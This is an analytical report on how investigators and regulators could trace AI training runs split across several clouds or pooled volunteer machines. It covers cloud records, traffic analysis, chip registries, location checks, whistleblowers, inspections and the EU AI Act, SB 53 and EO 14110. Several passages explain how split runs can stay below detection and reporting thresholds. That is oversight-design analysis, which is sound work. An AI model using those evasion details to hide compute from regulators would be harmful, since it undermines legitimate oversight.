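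Even a worker above D would probably have gone undetected. The algorithm looks for jobs that exchange data with each other, but these workers exchanged data only through Cloudflare. It also adds up each customer's jobs separately, and this run had at least 70 identifiers. Unless one customer owned most of them, no customer's total would have come close to a legal limit.

So the scheme would almost certainly not have flagged the run. In one respect that is right, because the whole run was far below the EU's threshold. Even the combined speed of the workers active in an average round would have been almost exactly at the limit R.

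More worryingly, a larger run of the same kind could also escape detection. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would take about 2,700 such workers, each still doing only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the sorting algorithm would miss every undeclared worker. The scheme works far better for a developer with a few large sites than for a crowd with many small ones.

### How much traffic can reveal

Kryś and colleagues think that how much data a cluster sends, and which addresses it contacts, might reveal that a training run is split in parallel across providers. But they expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and they warn that developers can probably disguise their traffic patterns. In 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk.

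Rahman is more pessimistic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see only its volume and route. In Rahman's simulations, training runs spread across scattered sites exceeded 10^25 FLOP while each site used less than 40 megabits a second. The average US home connection can download at 310 megabits a second and upload at 57. Rahman therefore rates the effectiveness of monitoring by internet providers as "very low" against both states and private groups, and prefers measures such as chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers.

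Covenant-72B supports the point about volume. A worker's traffic averaged about 8 megabits a second sent and 118 received over the run's 133 days, which a good home connection could carry. But few homes use their connection at full speed all day, so comparing the traffic with a connection's top speed makes it look more ordinary than it is. A constant 40 megabits a second adds up to 13 terabytes a month, which would stand out in most homes but not in a data centre.

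Rahman's rating also applies to internet providers, which don't know what machines their lines connect. A cloud company knows which chips a customer has rented, for how long and how heavily they are used. If it also finds regular transfers to other sites, it has much better evidence than an internet provider with the same traffic log. The rating is therefore a stronger argument against searching the internet for unknown sites than against combining the records of known cloud customers.

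Ansari cites a broader objection from Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic at best. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to catch every large run as it happens, but an investigator tracing where one particular model came from needs much less.

### Starting from a suspect

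An investigator who already has a company's name, from a tip or from one cloud's customer files, can send it to the other clouds along with the names of the company's owners and subsidiaries. The investigator can then ask for the matching bills, dates and traffic logs. Nobody has to agree on a value for D or monitor all customers. Heim and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which credible evidence that someone has trained an advanced model leads regulators to request checks from the clouds, much as tax authorities audit selected taxpayers.

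Traffic logs can then help show whether two accounts took part in the same run. In the six-cloud example, hourly exchanges over 90 days would leave about 2,160 transfers in each log. Matching times alone would be weak evidence because many automated jobs run every hour, but matching interruptions would be stronger. In standard DiLoCo, all the sites wait for the slowest one, so a two-hour failure at one cloud should delay the next exchange at the other five. Several shared delays, along with similar amounts of data, would be hard to explain by chance. Decoupled DiLoCo would leave weaker evidence of this kind because its workers don't all wait for one another.

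The small size of each worker is also less of an obstacle to an investigator than to automatic reporting. A Covenant-72B worker is far below any sensible limit for automatic reporting, but once an investigator has its network address, perhaps from Cloudflare, the provider hosting it can find the billing record.

For this purpose, clouds would have to keep records and be able to produce them in comparable form, but they would not have to share them in advance. Heim and colleagues want reporting standardised across clouds so that developers can't escape oversight by splitting their work. They also suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request and keeping more detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them.

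### False alarms and secrets

Both approaches depend on telling training apart from other work, and the tools for this have improved quickly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports a classifier that is 98.2% accurate using ordinary chip readings, without accessing a customer's code or data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy from measuring a single chip's electricity use, a method that works even if the owner falsifies the chip's own readings.

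Even so, blanket monitoring would produce many false alarms. The telemetry classifier wrongly labels 3.06% of non-training samples as training. If clouds tested one half-minute sample from each of 10,000 customers who were not training anything, they would flag about 306 of them. If they tested only a list of 20 suspects, they would expect about 0.6 false alarms, and investigators could check each match by hand.

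Observing data centres' power use for longer would make training easier to detect. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the electricity use of whole data centres. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise raised the compute needed to train a model by 93 to 267%. The method should suit large DiLoCo sites because the chips within each site still work in step, but a single server in a busy building would be much harder to detect.

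Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect few clouds and few customers to be involved, and think missing a dangerous run would be worse. That tradeoff is reasonable for jobs above 10^24 FLOP. It would be much less reasonable if regulators lowered the limit to catch workers like those in Covenant-72B, because the lower limit would flag people who had rented a single server for a few months. Even correctly identifying a job as training is little evidence of wrongdoing, because most training is legal.

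Sharing records would also reveal business secrets. A competitor could use the size and dates of a customer's jobs to predict when that customer would release its next model. Sharing would be especially awkward between Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which both rent out machines and develop AI models. Heim and colleagues warn that such exchanges could raise antitrust problems and must comply with privacy law. Europe's top court has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States, so an international body would need a firmer legal basis. A neutral body that received only coded identities and totals would reduce these risks, but it would be less able to recognise subsidiaries or pooled machines.

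Banking shows that such a system can work on a large scale, and how much it can cost. US banks report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury agency that received $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, and 166 national agencies share financial intelligence through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. A scheme limited to the largest cloud customers should cost far less.

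### What clouds share now

Heim and colleagues found from cloud providers' privacy policies that the providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit risk. This could help providers notice that two accounts used the same stolen card or false identity. It would not reveal that two paying customers were training one model, because detecting that requires records of compute and traffic.

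Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers share information, in a way that protects privacy, to catch customers who split their purchases among them. Seferis and Fist hope that some providers will start before any law requires it, but they don't name any that have. For now, an investigator should expect to collect records from each company separately and match them alone.

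## What evidence exists outside the cloud providers?

An investigator can also look for evidence that cloud companies don't control. A split run needs at least as many chips as a single-site run, and usually more, because separate copies of a model learn less efficiently. The developer also has to deal with more sites and suppliers, and may need more staff. Sellers, banks and employees may therefore still have evidence of the run long after the cloud companies have deleted their logs.

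### Can scattered sites stay out of sight?

In 2025, Lennart Heim, who led the study of cloud records, and Konstantin Pilz, another researcher on compute governance, argued that fears about scattered training were overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Anyone else would have to build sites that were still too big to keep secret and lay fibre-optic cables between them, which would be easy to spot.

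The argument about size is strong for the largest runs. Satellite detection is reliable for sites above 10 megawatts, and a single run may need 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to some projections. That run would have to be spread over 500 sites to keep each one down to 10 megawatts. The argument is weaker for smaller runs. The earlier example of 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 9,700 H100s, which draw roughly 13 megawatts. One site of that size would be conspicuous, but if the run were split equally across six sites, each would draw only about 2.2 megawatts.

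The argument about cables applies mainly to conventional training, because DiLoCo and similar methods can use existing internet links. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might remove the need for large sites and new cables.

The part of the argument that holds up best is that a few companies own most of the chips. Someone had to buy each of the 9,700 H100s, however many sites share the run. But about 4.5 million of the world's frontier AI chips have no publicly known owner, more than 450 times as many as this run needs. A list of known owners is therefore a good place to start looking, but the owners of the chips used in the run may not be on it.

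### Who bought the chips

Sales records already exist for most chips. Chip makers sell to server builders and resellers, who sell to data centres, and each sale produces an invoice. Exporting advanced chips may also require a licence that names the recipient. These records can show who acquired the hardware and when, and they help trace past training runs because businesses keep them for years.

They are less reliable about where the chips went next. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can check how a buyer uses the chips and notice if they pass through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

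Nvidia may now hold a more useful record, because it reportedly requires neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to hand over lists of their customers and how much capacity each customer needs before it allocates chips to them. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information and notes that Nvidia has not published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia could see when the same customer appears on several neoclouds' lists, which the neoclouds can't see for themselves. But the lists would show what customers planned to rent, so an investigator would still need bills to establish what they used.

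A chip registry, which is still a proposal, would require owners to report when they acquired each chip, transferred it or took it out of use. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against scattered training because such runs need more hardware.

Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a registry as part of a treaty to halt risky development of superhuman AI. Under the draft described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In the TPP units that US export rules use, the limit is 253,440. One of Covenant-72B's workers, with eight B200s, would exceed it:

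8 × 36,000 = 288,000

A single INTELLECT-1 server, with eight H100s, would reach only half the limit. But the draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are connected to work on the same job, so it would have covered the INTELLECT-1 run as a whole.

For rented machines, a chip registry would mostly give an investigator the name of a cloud company, and the investigator would then have to ask that company who the customer was. The registry would help more with privately owned machines, whose owners may have kept no logs. For tracing, it would also have to keep old entries, because a chip's current owner may have bought it after the training run.

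### Where the chips were

A registry depends on owners telling the truth about where their chips are. A location check tests this by measuring how long a signal takes to travel:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends back the result.
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
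4. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

If the reply takes 2 milliseconds:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.002 s / 2 = 200 km

Congestion or an indirect cable route delays a chip's reply to a server, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A quick enough reply to a server in Singapore therefore proves that the chip is not in China. A slow reply proves little by itself. Checks from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

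Rahman wrote in May 2026 that hardware with such checks built in did not yet exist, and that chips already in use could not be upgraded unless they had suitable firmware. Software has since begun to provide some of these checks. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool combines server readings with signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

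The GPU location tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the world. Nvidia has given no date for requiring overseas customers to install it and has not said whether the requirement applies to machines that neoclouds already own, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). For now, an investigator should expect most chips used in a past run to have no location history.

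Even a complete history would be imprecise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The check could establish which country a chip was in, and often which city, but not which of several nearby data centres. It would also not show who was renting the chip or what the chip computed.

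A meter built into each chip could record how much work it did. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and its traffic with other chips, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging. One proposal would add 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip, all of them deducting from a usage allowance as the chip worked. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up:

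10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5% of an H100's transistors

Secure meters would take up little chip area, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. Investigators could add up the meter readings no matter how many clouds had shared the run, but they would still need other evidence of which model the run produced.

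### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location tracking or something like it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods including location signals and periodic audits.

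The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later decision to require its own tool makes Foster's account more plausible.

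The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

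The committee's text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Chips already in a foreign data centre would seem to be exempt until a company re-exports or transfers them, and so would chips that stay in the United States. The law would also create evidence only about future runs. The quality of that evidence would depend on the method the Commerce Department chose, since a yearly audit gives a much less detailed history than an hourly signal.

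### Following the money

A developer has to pay for computing however many clouds it uses. In the six-cloud example, the total rent is $30 million to $84 million, the same as if one cloud hosted the whole run. Splitting the run creates more invoices and payments, and banks and accountants keep copies of these records, as do the clouds. US banks have to keep many transaction records for five years, while some clouds delete their technical logs after 90 days.

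Payments could even help fill in a missing bill. In the three-country example, the third cloud company is in a country that may never answer a French prosecutor. It supplied about 706,000 chip-hours, which would cost $2.1 million at $3 an hour. Suppose the customer's own bank, in a country that does cooperate, has a record of that payment. The prosecutor doesn't know the price per hour, but could assume it was between $1.50 and $4:

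$2.1 million / $4 = 525,000 chip-hours

$2.1 million / $1.50 = 1.4 million chip-hours

At 40% utilisation, that is between 0.75 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is 1 × 10^24, so the payment gives a useful estimate of the missing third of the run. The estimate would be less useful if the payment also covered storage or other jobs, or if another company had paid.

Rahman thinks that purchases large enough for a big hidden run are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them, and suggests auditing organisations suspected of making undeclared purchases. But so many companies now spend tens of millions of dollars on AI computing that spending alone may not identify a suspect. Financial records are much more useful for testing a suspicion that came from another source. They are less useful for a pooled run like Covenant-72B, where each contributor pays for its own machines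 and there may be no single large buyer.

### Insiders

An engineer who worked on a run can say which model it produced, a link that cloud records normally lack. Insiders can also say who gave the orders and where the remaining documents are, and what they know doesn't disappear after 90 days. Much of what is known about Chinese developers' rentals in Southeast Asia came from people who talked to journalists.

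Rahman argues that splitting a run makes a leak more likely because more people have to buy, install and maintain the machines. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each person who knows about a run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

20 people: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

500 people: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

But this counts only people who know what they are working on. If a developer rents machines from six clouds, the clouds' technicians maintain them, along with thousands of others, and have no particular reason to know what any customer is training. The developer might need only a few more engineers than it would for one site. MIRI assumes a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, while Rahman's paper refers to hundreds or thousands.

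Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties resulting from their reports, and its programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar scheme for violations of chip export rules and allow anonymous reports. The Senate had passed it by May 2026, according to Rahman. It is not one of the three chip bills that lawmakers agreed to attach to the defence bill, and it is unclear whether the House has acted on it.

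That act would reward reports about smuggled chips, but not about an undeclared training run on legally bought chips. Rahman wants a parallel programme for training runs. Whistleblowers' legal protection is also patchy. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when leaving OpenAI by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The paper also notes that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so someone who reveals a training run may have little protection if the developer didn't have to declare it.

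### Inspections

Inspectors can check that chips are where the owner says they are and look for files and documents that connect one site to others. Nvidia already visits some customers after shipping chips, and has said it will continue. These visits check whether the hardware is still there, not what customers trained on it.

The treaty that MIRI supports would go further, allowing short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia began in 2011 under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 a year. Rahman argues that evidence from a single site could be enough to expose a whole training run spread across many sites, and recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue when one site drops out.

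Short notice is important for audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to remove evidence. The word "periodic" neither requires nor rules out surprise visits.

Inspections are less useful for tracing a run that has already finished. The chips look the same whatever they trained, and a rented server may have had several customers since. An inspector who examined one of INTELLECT-1's servers a year after the run would probably have learned little. A site the developer owned would be more promising, because it might still hold old checkpoints, purchase records and lists of other sites.

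### How MIRI rates these measures

Rahman rated how well several measures would work against a developer that was trying to hide a scattered run:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters with large amounts of memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
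| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |

These ratings are one author's untested judgements, from an institute that favours a treaty restricting AI development. They also assume that governments have put each measure into practice. That assumption matters a great deal in the last row, where limits on internet speed get a high rating against private groups even though Rahman considers them infeasible.

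The weaker ratings against states are convincing. One country's reward programme can't easily reach people working on another government's project, and a government could make its own chips or leave them out of the registry. Rahman accepts that no single measure would stop a determined state and recommends combining them. For example, the memory rule could make inspections and whistleblowing more effective, because Rahman estimates that it would force a hidden run to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Inspectors would have more places to look, and potential whistleblowers would have more to report.

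MIRI concludes that its treaty would make a secret run "highly unlikely" to stay secret. That conclusion assumes the United States and China have already located most of the world's chips and are cooperating on inspections. An investigator today has neither advantage. The ratings also apply to catching hidden runs, while tracing starts with a published model and often a suspect, so financial records and insiders are more useful for tracing than their ratings in the table.

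### What the coordinator and the model reveal

The coordinator of a training run spread across many providers probably has the best single set of records, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1. Investigators would want to check those records against payment records, since a coordinator can delete or rewrite its own logs.

Developers also reveal a lot voluntarily, because researchers like to publish. In December 2026, CNBC reported that a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, had used sixteen American chips to train a model that identifies targets in satellite images. The evidence seems to have come from a paper by the company's researchers, according to *American Chips, Dead American Soldiers, and Trump’s 25% Cut* in the partisan newsletter This Will Hold (2026). A run on sixteen chips would have been too small to spot by satellite or to meet any reporting threshold.

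The published model can help show who trained it and when. Its settings and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, may match those of a developer's earlier models. If the model can accurately describe an unexpected event from March without access to outside sources, training must have continued into March or later. Published code may include the names of the people who wrote it or of internal systems. This evidence doesn't depend on how many sites took part, because they all contributed to the same final file. For the same reason, there is no established way to tell from the weights how many sites there were or who owned them.

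Private training data can leave a particularly distinctive trace in a model. In 2024, a team of students released a model called Llama3-V, and developers in China noticed that it closely resembled their own MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo slips that the Chinese team had scanned and labelled but never published, and both made similar mistakes. The students withdrew the model, and two of them apologised. The match was strong evidence of where the weights came from, but when a model is built from another's weights, such traces may identify only the original developer.

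## Does the law treat a split run as one run?

Whether splitting a run changes a developer's legal duties depends on what the law counts. The main rules on AI models in the EU and California count all the compute that goes into a model, so they still apply when the work is divided among six clouds. However, they depend on the developer's own figures, which no single cloud in a split run has the records to check. Other rules count the machines in one building or the computing that one cloud sells to one customer, and every part of a split run may fall below their limits.

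### Counting the whole model

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of obligations for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used" for a model's training and sets no condition on where the machines are.

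California's limit is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 doesn't mention location either.

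INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B fall below most of these limits:

| Limit | INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10^22 FLOP) | Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10^23) | Six-cloud example (3 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: 10^23 | Below | Above | Above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk: 10^25 | Below | Below | Above |
| California, frontier model: 10^26 | Below | Below | Below |

Later runs may soon exceed these compute limits. If the compute used in pooled runs keeps growing sixfold a year, as it did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, a run would pass the EU's limit in autumn 2027 and California's around the start of 2029. At the 20-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, a run would pass the EU's limit in early 2027 and California's in late 2027.

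Developers also have to count some computing on other people's machines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says the EU total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards, but excludes failed experiments. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 on attempts produced by strangers' machines, and that computing would probably count towards the model's total.

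The EU rules are less clear when different companies train a model in turn. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model as part of the same model. Another company that modifies it normally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold for that type of model. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for most general-purpose models and 3.3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. By this test, Prime Intellect would be responsible for INTELLECT-2 only if its reinforcement learning used more than a third as much compute as training QwQ-32B. The Commission expected few modifications to be that large in 2025, but the growth of reinforcement learning may make them more common.

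### Who is responsible for a joint run?

The AI Act places these duties on a model's "provider", the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. When many parties build a model together, the Commission says in its guidelines that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". Depending on the case, the group itself might be the provider.

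Prime Intellect would probably be the provider of INTELLECT-1 if the model were large enough to count as general-purpose. It would still have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before the rules began to apply in August 2025. Covenant-72B is above the general-purpose limit and came out after that date. Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for its provider because it wrote the run's rules and published checkpoints, whereas the contributors didn't release the model under their own names. The contributors' anonymity therefore makes little difference to who has the legal duties, though it makes Covenant AI's account of the run harder to check.

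Uploading a model to a public site counts as putting it on the market, even if downloads are free, but only if done "in the course of a commercial activity". Covenant AI was a company whose contributors earned cryptocurrency, so it would have trouble arguing that the run was not commercial. Hobbyists who shared a model without any business interest would have a better case.

The law is even harder to apply to a run without a coordinator. In Long's Protocol Learning, thousands of pseudonymous participants would own shares in a model that nobody could download. The guidelines would allow the Commission to treat the whole group as the provider, but it would still have to find someone to pay a fine. It would probably look for whoever wrote the software or sold access to the model in Europe.

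SB 53 is less explicit about joint runs. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and requires that the person has used, or intends to use, roughly the full 10^26 operations. The act's definitions include "affiliate" and "property" but not "person", so a court would have to look elsewhere to decide whether an informal group counts as a person.

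If a future run like Covenant-72B passed 10^26 operations, each contributor could say that it had used far too little computing to be a frontier developer. The organiser could say that it only set the rules and the contributors used the computing. The organiser's argument looks weak, because the definition includes anyone who "initiated" the training, and a company that assigns data to thousands of machines is arguably using them. But if six equal partners started a run together, it would be much less clear whether each partner, the group, or nobody met the definition.

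Company size also matters, because SB 53 requires only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that figure, but an affiliate is a company under common control, so six independent partners wouldn't have to add up their revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short transparency report when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

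### Proving that a model was over the limit

The developer in the six-cloud example would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to put its model on the EU market. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, since they have to plan and reserve the machines in advance. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the estimate should also be accurate to within 30%.

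Splitting the run doesn't make any of this harder for the developer, because its own plans cover all six clouds. Even Covenant AI, which couldn't count tokens exactly, might have met the standard. Its final checkpoint was number 6,190, about 13% more than the roughly 5,500 rounds its token estimate implies.

If the developer doesn't report the model, the Commission can still classify it as posing systemic risk and fine the developer. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the legal test, even if the Commission finds out much later. But the Commission first needs evidence, and none of the six cloud providers' bills shows more than 10^25 FLOP.

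How many bills an investigator needs depends on how far the run was above the limit. The table assumes, as before, that each cloud has a 90% chance of still having its records:

| Size of run, split equally among six clouds | Each cloud's share | Bills needed to pass 10^25 FLOP | Chance that enough survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 6 | 53% |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5 | 89% |
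| 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 3 | 99.9% |

With a single cloud, the chance would be 90% in every row. Lost records are therefore mainly a problem for runs just above the limit. For the largest run in the table, splitting raises the chance, because half the bills can be lost without affecting the result. These figures assume that the investigator has found all six clouds and linked the accounts, which may be the hardest part. The bills would also give only an upper bound on the model's compute.

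The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This requires access to the model but no billing or training records. The classification would help the Commission regulate a powerful model trained across many providers, but it wouldn't prove how much compute the training used.

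### What developers have to write down

The technical documentation that the AI Act requires could be one of the best records for tracing who trained a model. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says it must describe the training process, the computational resources and the energy used, and that the EU's AI Office can request it. The developer has to keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use, long after many cloud providers have deleted their technical logs.

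But developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this documentation or have a representative in the EU unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a model must have public weights, free access and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. If Covenant-72B meets those conditions, Covenant AI has to publish a summary of the training data but doesn't have to document the computing. Covenant-72B's weights don't show who supplied the machines, although the Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are already transparent. Long's proposed network would not qualify, because it would sell access and keep the weights from the public.

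SB 53 produces even less evidence about compute. A frontier developer's transparency report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer doesn't have to disclose how much compute the training used or where it happened. If developers redact part of a published document, they must keep the unredacted text for five years, but that helps only if the document contained useful information.

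The act's whistleblower protections could help more. The act bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. An engineer who knew that a company had failed to publish a required report might have protection that ordinary whistleblower laws don't clearly provide. Rahman notes that violations carry penalties of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a run on this scale.

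Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers to report their own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. This was a weakness even when each run took place in one building, but a regulator could at least have compared the developer's figure with the building owner's bill.

California may look at this problem soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, the department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and whether developers can tell before training begins. A limit on total compute makes it easy for developers to tell in advance, since they plan their runs, but hard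 for outsiders to verify when the records are scattered.

### Counting machines in one place

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained both kinds of rule. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order separately required reports on computing clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected by fast links, and could together perform 10^20 operations a second.

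Ansari gives the minimum connection speed as 100 gigabits a second. Rahman gives 300, but describes the order together with the Commerce Department's later proposed rule for implementing it. Either figure would have excluded INTELLECT-1, whose links between sites ran at 4 gigabits a second or less, and Core Automation's 25-gigabit link between two distant clusters. The machines also had to be in the same data centre, so a faster link would have made no difference.

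The limit on computing speed was very high. At 989 trillion operations a second, a cluster would have needed:

10^20 / (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The six-cloud example uses about 1,600 H100s at each site, or 1.6% of the limit. A single building with all 9,700 would still have been below a tenth of the limit. Splitting a run mattered under this rule only for the very largest operators. The question became moot when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

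On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came closer to what an investigator would need. It would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. According to National Law Review, it would also have let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to US clouds, and required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to report foreigners they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Including resellers would have helped investigators follow chains of intermediaries.

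The proposal didn't necessarily exempt one part of a split run. It covered any transaction that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model", according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Renting out a sixth of the machines for such a model arguably meets that description. But the cloud company also had to know about the training or be aware that it was highly probable. A company that saw 1,600 busy chips and hourly traffic to other sites might suspect a larger run, but it couldn't be sure of the model's size.

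The identification rule also would not have covered domestic customers, so an American company such as Prime Intellect could have rented machines without these checks.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025, still describes the rule as a proposal the department had not completed. Revoking Biden's order removed only part of the proposal's legal basis. According to Gibson Dunn, it also rested on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in the last days of his first term. US export rules have since introduced some checks on who owns data centres' customers, but those rules address access by China and other restricted countries.

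### Registering smaller clusters

Researchers have proposed far lower limits with split runs in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out the treaty that MIRI supports. According to Rahman's summary, governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, and would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would both have been legal but monitored under these limits.

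To support those limits, the treaty would set the registration threshold for clusters at 16 H100s, about 6,300 times lower than the threshold in Biden's order. The treaty counts chips working on the same job as one cluster, so on paper it would treat a split run as one run even if every site were small. But a government that didn't know about the small sites couldn't know they were connected, so enforcing this part of the rule would depend on honest owners, informants or inspections.

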